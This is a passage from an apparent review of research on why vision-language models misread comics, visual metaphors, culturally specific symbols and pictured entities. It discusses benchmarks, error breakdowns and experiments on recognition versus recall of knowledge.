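Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When ‘Yes’ Meets ‘But’*, expanded Hu and colleagues' dataset to 1,262 comics by several artists, some with Chinese, English or Russian text, and kept the same four tasks. By their count, 86% of the comics require "social knowledge", which includes cultural references and awareness of events as well as commonsense. GPT-4o was the best model at choosing the message (80.4%) and Qwen2-VL-72B at choosing the title (81.3%). Three people who tried 50 of the comics did better than any model on both tasks. All the VLMs tested date from 2024 or earlier.

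The researchers sorted common errors into three types:

- *Visual perception errors* are misidentified objects. GPT-4o described flower petals as slices of ham.
- *Key element omissions* leave out the detail that carries the joke. In a comic about a "50% off" sale, the shop sells only half of each garment, and GPT-4o's description didn't mention this.
- *Incorrect associations* add things that the comic does not show. Qwen2-VL-72B interpreted a drawing of a nearly empty paper roll as part of a tutorial.

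Liang and colleagues found these errors in the models' literal descriptions, so the list can't include mistakes that arise only when a model interprets a correctly described image. But it does show that many failures start before interpretation. For example, a model that fails to detect the half-shirts can't use what it has learned about shopping to interpret them.

Two more experiments point to problems with seeing. All the models improved when they received a human-written description along with the comic. When they wrote their own description first, four of the five got worse at choosing titles, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell from 77.1% to 58.6%. The models' descriptions apparently contained errors that misled them. But the human descriptions may have helped with more than seeing, because the annotators revised each one together with an explanation of the comic's contradiction, so they knew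 which details mattered and could include them.

The evidence about inference is less consistent. In Hu and colleagues' original test, ChatGPT worked only from descriptions of the comics generated by LLaVA-1.6-13B. It chose the right message 75.9% of the time, compared with 69.2% for LLaVA, which was given the comics themselves. This suggests that LLaVA's descriptions contained information that LLaVA could not use to choose the message. In YesBut V2, however, GPT-4 scored only 61.9% from LLaVA's descriptions, while LLaVA itself scored 70.4%.

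Training on text alone also helped. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 20,000 contradictory scenes with questions about them, and used these to train only the language part of three VLMs. LLaVA-Next-7B improved by 8.6 percentage points at choosing the correct message, with its image encoder unchanged. It may have become better at inference, but it may also have learned what correct options tend to sound like, since GPT-4 had drafted the benchmark's options.

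### Adding social knowledge

Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of knowledge by adding a note to the prompt with the social knowledge needed for each comic. Every VLM they tested did better or about as well as before. They conclude that the models' own knowledge may be "insufficient or inadequately activated". If the problem is activation, the models need help choosing among the facts they already have, rather than more facts.

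The experiment can't separate the effect of supplying a missing fact from the effect of pointing out which fact is relevant, because a note does both. For the duck comic, the note might be that many people feel protective towards animals but still eat meat. Any recent language model already has this information, but the note would still help because it picks out one relevant fact from thousands and comes close to stating the comic's point.

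GPT-4 drafted the notes when asked what social knowledge each comic required, and people then corrected them. This suggests that much of the knowledge was available to models. If a model can write such a note on request but does better when given one, its problem is applying the knowledge. Researchers could confirm this by having each model write its own notes, or by testing it on the facts without showing the comic.

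Missing knowledge has a clearer effect when a comic depends on language, such as a pun or an idiom. On comics without any text, GPT-4o chose the correct message 82.4% of the time, compared with 77.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B. On comics whose humour depends on a particular language, Qwen led by 83.4% to 77.9%. Much of the text in the dataset is Chinese, and Liang and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because its Chinese is better. If so, the result depended on knowledge of a language rather than of everyday norms.

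### Ordinary scenes and current models

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026, tests much newer models. Its tasks use 288 photographs and other still images and 234 video clips. They cover what a scene implies, such as what just happened, whether a car would fit into a gap, what somebody intends, or who will be served next. The researchers rejected tasks that needed specialist knowledge or that a close-up would immediately answer. Three reviewers in turn had to approve each task, and only 15% of the original 3,466 were kept. The researchers warn that agreement among a narrow group of annotators doesn't make their reading of someone's feelings universal.

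People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models at 53.6%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. Questions about motives, roles and manners, which are closest to what comics require, were the hardest. The models averaged 24.4% on these, compared with 34.1% on the other three groups, while GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% on them and people scored 89.1%. Nobody composed these scenes to make a point, so the test covers only some of what a reader needs to understand a comic.

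To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 of the models. They grouped the causes into three families. *Perception* means misreading something the scene shows, *latent inference* means missing or misreading something it only implies, and *reasoning* means drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

| Cause of failure | All | Still images | Video |
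|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53.2% | 66.3% | 38.4% |
| Latent: missed the decisive cue | 21.3% | 15.2% | 28.1% |
| Latent: misread motion or sequence | 7.9% | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Latent: misread a hidden quantity | 7.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Latent: misread intent, feeling or relationship | 4.4% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning | 5.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

The remaining 0.6% were attempts without a definite answer.

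### Missing commonsense or unused commonsense

The four latent causes add up to 41% of the failures, but this figure does not measure the share due to missing commonsense. Claude could not choose missing knowledge as a cause because it was not on the list. Claude was also given only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so it could not check what was visible in the picture. Similarly, the 5.3% for reasoning does not measure how often models fail at *inference* in the broader sense of combining visual information with background knowledge. A model that identified everything in the duck comic but missed the idea of kindness to animals might well be counted as a latent failure instead.

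Over half of the latent failures are missed cues, which are often visible details. For a 30-second rugby clip, the question was which team probably won. After the whistle, several players in white raise their arms. Claude Opus 5 chose the other team on all three attempts, and described a kneeling player in white as being in "the classic posture of a beaten player". Its answer clearly drew on the fact that players' postures reveal who has won, but applied it to the wrong player. For a still image, GPT-6 Sol had to say what a robot would need to move by itself. It answered power and a program, although the robot was lying upside down with its wheels in the air. This error seems unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge that wheels have to touch the ground.

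Commonsense guides attention as well as inference. People look for raised arms after a final whistle because they know how winners behave. A model that has this knowledge but doesn't use it to decide where to look has failed at both seeing and inference. Counting missed cues as failures of seeing therefore probably overstates the role of seeing, which would account for about three quarters of all failures and over 80% of those with still images.

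The researchers got better evidence by giving four models tools to crop, enlarge and resample the same images and clips. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% and GPT-6 Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%. Across the four models, the tools fixed 34% of the missed-cue failures and 31% of those that involved intent, feeling or relationships. With the tools, Claude Opus 5 found the celebrating rugby players and chose the right team. In such cases the model must have had the knowledge it needed. The percentages probably somewhat overstate the benefit of looking more closely, because a second attempt without tools would also have fixed some errors, and the Claude models reasoned far more when they had the tools.

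More reasoning can help even without tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.5 points higher on the social questions at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest. Longer reasoning adds no new facts, so the model must have made better use of the knowledge it already had. Claude Opus 5.5 gained only 0.9 points, so the benefit varies by model.

*CREATE* (2026), a test of word associations, separates knowledge from its use more cleanly. Models see several pictures and must identify what connects them. All but one of the models solved at most 12.5% of the puzzles from the pictures. When they received the cue words as text, the models solved 53%, and the best solved 90%. They evidently had learned many of the associations but could not retrieve them from the pictures. The text also makes the task easier because a photograph can suggest many words, and the text gives the right one. But the models' wrong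 answers suggest that they also stopped too early, since 22.8% of these answers simply described what the photographs showed, compared with 8.9% of people's wrong guesses.

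## Symbols, visual metaphor and allegory

The ducks in Gudim's comic are literal, but in many political cartoons, posters and paintings, an object stands for something else. Sometimes a community has agreed on its meaning, as with the peach that stood for truthfulness. A viewer has to know the convention, so these pictures mainly test recall. In other pictures the artist makes a new comparison that a viewer can work out from ordinary knowledge, which mainly tests inference.

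### How a visual metaphor works

A *visual metaphor* shows one thing, the *target*, as another, the *source*. *Blending Concepts* (2026), which tests how well image generators draw such metaphors, describes the process as mapping one conceptual domain onto another. The viewer has to identify the target and the source, then decide which properties of the source apply to the target.

Suppose a cartoonist in 2008 drew a bank as a hospital patient on a drip. The bank is the target of the metaphor and the patient is the source. The viewer applies the patient's weakness, danger of death and need for outside help to the bank, but not the hospital gown. If the cartoonist instead drew the bank as a gambler begging outside a casino, it would still seem to need help but would no longer seem to deserve it.

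According to *Metaphorical Representation of the COVID-19 Pandemic's Economic Impact in Editorial Cartoons*, the target of a metaphor in an editorial cartoon is typically something in the news, and the source evokes features, attitudes or emotions that reflect the cartoonist's view, which is often negative. Identifying the target may therefore require knowledge of current events, even when the source is as familiar as a hospital bed.

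Some source domains are also familiar from other cartoons. *Metaphors in editorial cartoons representing the global financial crisis* (2011) analyses 25 metaphors in 30 cartoons about the 2008 crisis and finds that certain source domains recur. A reader who has seen many such cartoons, or a model trained on explanations of them, can recall what a sick patient usually means.

A sentence can signal a comparison with a word such as "like", but a drawing has no equivalent. Without a label or some knowledge of the news, a patient on a drip may just be a patient. This ambiguity can be useful. In a thesis on Algerian newspaper cartoons, Toumi (2022) argues that three cartoonists used metaphor and metonymy to get criticism of censorship past the censors during the civil war of 1992–2002. (Metonymy shows something associated with what is meant, such as a crown for a king.)

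The source of a metaphor can also have several properties that could carry over. When the poet André Breton compared a woman's waist to an hourglass, only the shape carried over. An hourglass in a skeleton's hand usually means that time is running out. A model may have learned both facts about hourglasses and still apply the wrong one.

### From metaphor to allegory

An *allegory* extends this kind of mapping across a whole scene. Several parts of the picture have counterparts outside it, and the relations between the parts matter too. "Dropping the Pilot" works this way:

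| In the drawing | What it stands for | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The ship | Germany | It needs skilled steering and can be wrecked |
| The pilot | Bismarck | He knows the dangerous waters |
| Climbing down the ladder | Bismarck's resignation | He gives up control while others stay aboard |
| Watching from the rail | Wilhelm II's part in it | He lets the pilot go and keeps the ship |

Understanding one part of the cartoon helps to interpret the others. A viewer who knows that the ship stands for Germany can guess that the pilot is someone who guided the country. But a mistake about one part can also lead to mistakes about the others. Someone who thinks the ship stands for the German navy may take the pilot for an admiral and the whole cartoon for a comment on naval command.

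Older allegorical paintings often provide fewer clues of this kind, because more of their parts depend on convention, as the peach does.

### One crane, two meanings

A Chinese viewer may see a painting of a crane beside a pine tree as a wish for long life and a good birthday present for a grandparent. *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of such pictures, and the benchmark's website lists the pine, plum blossom and crane as symbols of resilience, purity and longevity.

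A reader of medieval European bestiaries may think of vigilance instead. In these books, a crane standing guard holds a stone in its raised foot. If the crane falls asleep, the stone drops and wakes it. The bird and the raised leg are the same in both traditions, and nothing about a crane's appearance makes one meaning more correct than the other.

A model that has learned both meanings from text still has to choose between them. To choose correctly, it first has to recognise that the painting is Chinese, which the brushwork, the paper or a red seal may show. If it answers "vigilance", it has used knowledge from the wrong culture, which is different from lacking cultural knowledge in general.

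### Two benchmarks of implied meaning

Two related benchmarks test such pictures on a larger scale. To build *II-Bench*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 20,150 images from illustration websites. They removed duplicates and images with too much text, and people then discarded those without an implied meaning, leaving 1,222 illustrations, memes, posters, comics, logos and paintings. Fifty undergraduates wrote 1,434 questions about these images, each with six options, and labelled 955 of the images as containing a metaphor. Only 89 are paintings, so the benchmark probably provides little evidence about traditional allegory.

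Zhang and colleagues built the Chinese counterpart, CII-Bench, in much the same way. They narrowed 17,695 images to 698, and 30 undergraduates wrote 800 six-option questions about them. The set includes 130 traditional Chinese paintings.

These were the original results:

| | II-Bench | CII-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Qwen-VL-MAX, 74.8% | Qwen2-VL-72B, 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 54.1% |
| People, average | 90.3% | 78.2% |
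| Best person | 98.2% | 81.0% |
| Blind guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Liu and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the II-Bench leaderboard in June 2024 with 80.9%, and the model still ranked first in March 2026. The CII-Bench leaderboard has no models newer than those in the original study. The most recent comparable scores are in *MetaphorStar* (Zhang, Niu and Li, 2026), which used a separate set of 50 English-language images. Gemini 3 Pro got 76% of the multiple-choice questions right and GPT-4o 74%, a difference of one question. The test has too few questions to show how much models have improved since 2024.

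Part of the original scores came from the wording of the questions. Without the images, the language model Qwen2-7B scored 32.5% on CII-Bench, while Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM from the same family, scored 49.6% with them. By the retention formula, the text alone was enough for (32.5 − 16.7) / (49.6 − 16.7), or 48%, of the VLM's margin over chance. This estimate is rough because the two models were trained differently.

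### Is traditional culture the weak point?

Zhang and colleagues report that most models did worst on traditional Chinese culture, and attribute this to a lack of cultural knowledge. Their scores don't support the first claim. Traditional culture was the lowest-scoring of the six domains for only 4 of the 18 VLMs, although these included the best one. Twelve of the 18 did worse on everyday life than on traditional culture.

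People also found traditional culture the hardest domain. The gap between people and the best model was much larger on everyday life:

| CII-Bench domain | Qwen2-VL-72B | People, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 61.7% | 81.0% | 19.3 points |
| Society | 68.0% | 82.7% | 14.7 points |
| Politics | 79.2% | 87.7% | 8.5 points |
| Environment | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1 points |
| Art | 61.2% | 67.7% | 6.5 points |
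| Traditional culture | 59.9% | 65.9% | 6.0 points |

If missing cultural knowledge were the main reason models do worse than people, the gap should be largest on traditional culture. But the people in this comparison were only three Chinese PhD students, who may have lacked some of the same knowledge. A specialist in Chinese painting might have done much better, which would widen the gap.

The answer key may also be debatable. One question shows a lone figure looking at a snowy landscape, and the options include calm detachment from worldly affairs, sorrow at having no kindred spirit, and homesickness. Knowledge of Chinese painting should help a viewer choose, but the snow alone doesn't rule out any of them.

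Liu and colleagues similarly report that models did worse on art and psychology in II-Bench. This holds for psychology, where 19 of the 20 models scored below their own overall accuracy, but not for art, where 14 scored above it.

### Hints about mood and rhetoric

Both teams tested whether models did better with hints that stated the image's mood (positive, negative or neutral), its domain, or the rhetorical devices it used, such as metaphor or contrast.

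The mood hint raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on II-Bench and 0.7 points on CII-Bench. Both teams conclude that models have trouble understanding the emotions in images. Zhang and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the hint eliminates options. They labelled the snow painting as positive. A model given this label can rule out sorrow and inner sadness, and probably homesickness, without any knowledge of the painting.

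Telling models which rhetorical device an image used lowered their average accuracy by 0.3 points on II-Bench and 1.1 points on CII-Bench. Many of the questions already ask what metaphor the image contains, so the hint "metaphor" adds nothing to them. A more useful hint, which neither team tried, would name the metaphor's target or source. If a model misunderstood the bank cartoon until someone told it that the patient was a bank, its problem would be finding the target.

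### What went wrong in the errors

Each team also had experts sort 100 errors made by one model. For GPT-4V on II-Bench, the largest category was misunderstanding the metaphor (36%), followed by misunderstanding a detail (21%), interpreting the image superficially (15%), faulty reasoning (12%) and ignoring a detail (11%). The other 5% were refusals and unreadable answers. The metaphor category combines two causes. Liu and colleagues say GPT-4V sometimes understood parts of an image but got its theme wrong, and sometimes lacked the specific knowledge it needed.

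The categories for GPT-4o on CII-Bench are more useful, because missing cultural knowledge has its own:

| Cause of GPT-4o's error | Share |
|---|---|
| Overlooked text in the image | 23% |
| Overlooked something visual | 13% |
| Read too much into the image | 25% |
| Lacked cultural background knowledge | 16% |
| Reasoned superficially | 12% |
| Misunderstood something visual | 11% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about details it had overlooked, it could often answer correctly, so it had access to these details but hadn't used them to interpret the image. Such oversights resemble the missed cues in everyday scenes and account for more errors than missing cultural knowledge does. The 16% is only an estimate, since experts inferred the causes of errors from the model's answers, and a model may overlook a plum blossom because it doesn't know that the flower matters.

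GPT-4o also often chose a sweeping, abstract moral over a narrower, correct option. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before it answers, made such errors more common in some models. GLM-4V's score on CII-Bench fell from 60.9% to 48.8% with this prompting, and Zhang and colleagues found that models whose scores dropped often over-interpreted images they had previously got right.

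Some such answers are not clearly wrong. In one comic strip, somebody repeatedly tries to put out a candle with a feather. Three of the six answer options are that the strip criticises people who pursue things blindly, people who make reckless attempts, and people who act without thinking. These are so similar that a model can interpret the metaphor correctly and still pick the wrong one.

### Comics that mix cultures

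The images in CII-Bench come from the Chinese internet, so a model can assume that Chinese conventions apply. In *Culture in a Frame*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this assumption by putting several cultures into one picture. Their benchmark, C³B, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 2,220 comic images and 18,789 question-answer pairs.

There are three tasks, which are meant to get progressively harder:

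- *Extraction.* The model identifies the background cultures in a comic, then chooses the option that lists exactly the culturally typical objects in it.
- *Conflict.* The model says whether anything clashes with the background culture, then names what clashes. A samurai in a Mexican market would be an example.
- *Translation.* The model translates Japanese dialogue from published manga into five other languages.

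An image generator drew the 1,023 comics for the first two tasks. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted the answers about conflicts, and people corrected them.

Song and colleagues tested 11 open models, the most capable of which was Qwen2.5-VL. They also compared the models' average with people's on samples of 100 questions:

| | One culture: people | One culture: models | Four or five cultures: people | Four or five cultures: models |
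|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the cultures | 92.0% | 48.0% | 69.0% | 25.7% |
| List the objects | 77.0% | 28.8% | 51.0% | 25.5% |
| Say whether there is a conflict | 100% | 50.5% | 100% | 41.7% |
| Name the conflict | 60.0% | 1.9% | 35.0% | 1.3% |

Models named the conflict in only 1.9% of the single-culture comics (last row). Naming it requires identifying the culture and the objects, and models often got these wrong. If the two steps were independent, models would get both right for about 14% of these comics (48.0% × 28.8%), so earlier errors explain only part of the failure. The same calculation for people gives 71%, and they named the conflict in 60%.

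Some of the remaining failures had little to do with culture. LLaVA-NeXT kept answering "Nothing" when asked to name the conflict, and LLaVA-1.5 kept choosing option A in the object task. The published results may also contain a mistake, because InternLM-XC2.5 and InternVL2 have identical scores on the first three questions.

The researchers also tried adding the answers to the first two questions to the prompt for the last one. This raised the models' average on a combined score only from 19.2 to 19.8. The average is also 19.8 in the main results, where the last question builds on each model's own earlier answers, so the added answers probably contained many errors. If so, the models weren't given the correct answers, and the small gain doesn't show that they can't use cultural knowledge when they have it.

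C³B also provides little evidence about how well models understand symbols. To detect that a samurai is out of place in a Mexican market, a model has to recognise both, but it doesn't have to interpret what the samurai might stand for. The image was generated from a prompt for a cultural clash, so the samurai isn't there to make a point, as it would be if a satirist had drawn the scene.

### Naming a metaphor without options

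A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise a symbol's meaning, which is easier than producing it unprompted. Suppose a model describes the painting of the crane and the pine as a peaceful morning in the mountains, then is given six options, one of which is "a wish for long life". That option may cue the link between cranes and longevity that the model learned from text. A correct answer would show that the model could connect this fact to the picture when prompted, but not that it would have mentioned longevity without the options.

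A wrong answer can be more informative than a correct one. A model that doesn't choose "long life" even when it is among the options probably never learned the convention, or mistook the crane for another bird. But it may also have chosen a grander moral, as GPT-4o often did. Researchers could separate recall from recognition by asking an open question first and showing the options afterwards. If a model succeeds only with the options, it had the knowledge but didn't recall it from the picture alone.

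Multiple-choice and free-form questions can give very different results. In *MetaphorStar*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 72% on multiple-choice questions, close to Gemini 3 Pro, but got the lowest marks of any model for its free-form answers.

*M3R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 advertisements and social media posts that combine an image with text, and about half contain a metaphor. The model has to say whether there is a metaphor, name its target and source without being given options, and judge whether the mood is positive, neutral or negative. In one example, the target is a solar farm and the source is a flowing river. A model that answers "low-carbon development" and "environmental protection" has identified the topic but missed the comparison, though it might well have passed a six-option question about the message.

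GPT-5.5 got everything right for 18.4% of the items, the highest score among the general-purpose models. It was right about whether there was a metaphor only 59.3% of the time, not far above a coin flip. These scores are lower than it would get on ordinary images, because Jiang and colleagues kept only items on which five leading models, including GPT-5.5, had failed to agree. A program also graded the target and source by how similar their wording was to the reference answer, so it may have rejected some good answers.

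In a sample of 100 errors by GPT-4o, 43% came from relying on slogans and other text instead of the image. Another 26% named an abstract theme rather than the things being compared, and 21% came from misreading the image, often because one object replaced another or two were fused. The error analysis had no category for missing knowledge, but few of these errors seem to come from not knowing facts about rivers or solar panels.

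Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 8,989 examples with explanations, and its score rose from 10.8% to 37.9%. The labels were answers that at least three of the five leading models had agreed on. The training probably taught the model more about how to look for a target and a source, and how specifically to name them, than about what things symbolise.

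## Recognising what is shown and recalling what is known about it

A viewer can understand an advertisement that compares a solar farm to a river if they recognise a river, but to understand "Dropping the Pilot" they have to recognise one particular man and then recall something about him that the drawing doesn't show. VLMs often fail at this even when they have learned the fact. Researchers call the task a *two-hop problem*, because the model has to get from the picture to the entity and then from the entity to the fact.

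Most studies of this problem use factual questions about photographs, paintings and logos, such as where a building stands or whom an actor married. These questions have short, definite answers and need little inference, so they isolate recognition and recall better than questions about cartoons would. They may also be easier, because a photograph usually looks more like its subject than a caricature does.

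### The same question with a name and with a picture

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 popular entities. Nearly two thirds are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks, paintings and brand logos. Each entity has a picture and at least two factual questions, each in two versions. One names the entity, as in "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" The other shows a photograph of Williams and asks about "the subject of this image".

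The researchers first asked each VLM to name the subject of every picture, and kept only the entities it named correctly. A failure to recognise the subject therefore can't explain any difference between the two versions.

| | Entities recognised | Correct with the picture | Correct with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

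Every model did worse with the picture, by 4 to 18 percentage points. One common mistake was to answer a question about somebody's spouse, parent or child with the name of the person in the picture. The model had identified the person but had not gone on to name the relative. Pictures occasionally helped by offering a shortcut. For example, a French national team shirt suggests that the athlete wearing it speaks French.

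The first column shows that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised only 6% of the entities and Qwen2-VL 20%. The difference between results with the picture and with the name measures only errors made after recognition, so it leaves out these models' far more frequent failures to recognise the entity.

### Recognition that comes too late

A likely reason for the difference is how a language model is built. It processes its input through a fixed series of layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each layer, *attention* moves information between positions in the input, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Earlier research on text models suggests that MLPs in the early layers supply many of the facts associated with a name.

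If a user types "Bismarck", the name is present from the first layer. The early MLPs can add associated facts, such as his office and his resignation, and later layers pick out the one that answers the question. If the user supplies a portrait instead, the first layers receive vectors for patches of a face, and the model may need half its layers to turn these into something that works like the name. By then the information has passed the layers that would normally add the facts, and it can't return to them before the model produces its next token.

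Cohen and colleagues estimated the layer by which a VLM has moved the subject's identity from the image positions to the text. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B two pictures separately and, at a chosen layer, replaced the image vectors of one run with those of the other. When they did this in the first half of the layers, the model mostly named the subject of the swapped-in picture. From about layer 20, it named the original subject, because the identity had already moved to the text. That left only about 12 layers for recalling a fact about the subject. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B, the change came at about layers 17 and 24.

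This experiment gives only the latest point at which the model could have recognised the subject, because the model might have done so earlier and passed the information on later. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this by training simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the vectors at each layer. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards, while in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B they did well from the start.

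These two models also lost little or nothing when a picture replaced the name. Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs' answers about pictures with text-only answers, which came from the underlying language model or, for models trained on images from the start, from the same model. Each comparison used 1,000 questions about entities that the VLM had correctly identified. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. These are some of the results, with and without chain-of-thought:

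| | Name | Picture | Name, with chain-of-thought | Picture, with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

To test whether missing the early layers causes the problem, the researchers recorded the outputs of the early MLPs when the language model read the name, then copied these outputs into the VLM while it processed the picture. They tested three LLaVA models on questions that only the text model had answered correctly. Copying the outputs fixed an average of 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when the same outputs were copied to random positions. The early layers evidently matter, but almost two thirds of the errors remained. Late recognition may explain only part of the loss, or the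 copied outputs may have fitted poorly because training on images had also changed the language model inside each VLM.

Chain-of-thought can get round this problem because once a model has written "this is Bismarck", the name is part of its text input and passes through every layer. It shrank the gap between giving the model a name and showing it a picture from 12 points to 1 for Pixtral-Large and from 4 to 0 for GPT-4o, although LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit. Most current models reason before they answer, so late recognition is probably a smaller problem for them, provided they write down the right name.

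Language models have similar trouble without pictures. To say who succeeded the chancellor whom Wilhelm II dismissed in 1890, a model must first identify Bismarck and then recall his successor. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) attributes some failures on such questions to models completing the first step, or hop, in layers too late for the second. When the researchers copied information from a later layer back into an earlier one, the models often answered correctly. More recent models still have this weakness. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combined two facts from memory only 37 to 64% of the time with reasoning switched off, although they could recall each fact separately. A picture adds a hop to any question, so it can turn an easy question into a two-hop one.

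### Sorting the failures one decision at a time

Late recognition affects a model only when it recognises the entity and knows the fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, from July 2026, uses a series of tests to sort errors and find out how common such cases are. It tests four open VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about plants and animals from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. These counts exclude any question that at least one of the models answered correctly when a blank white image replaced the picture.

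They make four decisions about each question:

1. *Does the model recognise the entity?* The researchers ask whether the picture shows, for example, a pale tussock moth, then repeat the question with three other insects. A model passes if it says yes to the right name and no to the other three. Otherwise they label the case an "unknown entity".
2. *Was the picture too poor?* The datasets contain mostly clear pictures, so the researchers blur and compress some recognisable ones until the model no longer recognises the entity. These artificial cases are "visual-evidence failures".
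3. *Does a model that recognises the entity answer the original question correctly?* If so, the case is a success.
4. *If not, does it succeed when the question includes the name?* The picture stays, but "this actor" becomes "Tom Cruise". If the model now answers correctly, the case is an "unrecallable fact". If it is still wrong, the case is an "unknown fact".

The shares below leave out the artificially degraded pictures. The ranges cover the four models.

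| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Success | 34.9% at best | 20.8% at best |

Unknown facts were usually the largest group of failures. The percentages for unknown facts are out of all questions, so their share of the errors is higher. Gemma 3 12B, the best model on PopVQA, got 65.1% of the questions wrong, and unknown facts made up about 57% of those errors.

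The label "unknown fact" is fairly convincing, because the model failed even when the question included the entity's name. "Unrecallable fact" is less certain. A model might pass the recognition test by accepting "pale tussock moth" and rejecting a beetle, a dragonfly and a grasshopper, but be unable to name the moth unprompted. Its real problem might then still be recognition. The researchers acknowledge that a model can also pass while identifying the entity too coarsely to answer a detailed question about it.

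They then tested whether diagnosing a failure correctly could help fix it. They trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure from each model's internal state before it answered, and GPT-5 supplied the matching help. For a visual-evidence failure, it provided a clearer picture. If the model did not know the entity, GPT-5 gave its name and a short description. If the model knew the fact but could not recall it, GPT-5 rewrote the question to include the entity's name, and if the model did not know the fact, GPT-5 supplied a few relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Gemma, for example, went from 31.0% to 63.9% on PopVQA.

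The gains show that the help worked, but they are weaker evidence that the diagnoses were right. The classifiers could barely tell facts the model didn't know from facts it couldn't recall, scoring 53.5 on a measure where random guessing gets 49.8. In most settings, the largest share of the gains came from unknown facts, where GPT-5 could supply facts that contained the answer. The gains are also measured against the original answers, so they don't show how much better it is to match the help to the diagnosis than to give every question the same help.

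### A different main cause in newer models

Min, Kim and colleagues (November 2026) conclude in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* that the main problem is recognition. They tested four VLMs that reason before answering (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, another dataset about pictured entities. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Luna, read each wrong answer with the model's reasoning and judged that the model had mistaken the entity for another one in 76.3% of the errors. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly.

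The 84.9% is a share of the recognition failures, which are themselves only a share of the errors. Naming the entity therefore fixed about 65% of all errors (0.763 × 0.849):

| Type of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity, but correct answer once named | 64.8% |
| Wrong entity, and still wrong once named | 11.5% |
| Right entity, but wrong answer | 23.7% |

Facts the models didn't know could account for at most the last two rows, or about 35% of the errors. These percentages are shares of the errors, so the effect on overall accuracy is smaller. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of the ViQuAE questions correctly. If the averages apply to it, naming the entity would correct its answers to about 29% of all the questions.

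Part of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the datasets. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, the same four models lacked far more of the facts they were asked for on iNaturalist than on PopVQA. One iNaturalist question asks for the height range of the sweet cherry tree, which few texts mention. Questions about obscure facts produce knowledge failures when the thing shown is familiar. Recognition failures occur when the thing is hard to identify but the fact is well known.

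The models that Min and colleagues tested are also newer and write out their reasoning, which helps a model recall facts about an entity it has recognised. These models should make fewer recall errors, so recognition failures should make up a larger share of their errors.

The two papers define recognition differently. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether an insect is a pale tussock moth, but calls it a gypsy moth in its own reasoning. The model passes the first paper's yes/no test. If the name then leads it to the right answer, the researchers label the case an unrecallable fact. Min and colleagues' judge would label the same case a recognition failure.

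A rough calculation shows that the choice of recognition test can't explain the whole disagreement. Suppose that every unknown entity and every unrecallable fact was really a recognition failure that supplying the name would fix. On PopVQA, these failures would make up as much as 44% of all questions, more than the 37 to 38% that were unknown facts, so recognition could become the main cause for some models. On iNaturalist, they would make up at most 48%, still less than the 51% or more that were unknown facts.

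A cartoon about a prominent politician is probably closer to Min and colleagues' questions than to the one about the cherry tree. Models can probably recall the main facts about the politician, as long as the events came before their knowledge cutoff, but the drawing may make the politician harder to recognise.

### Finding the detail that identifies someone

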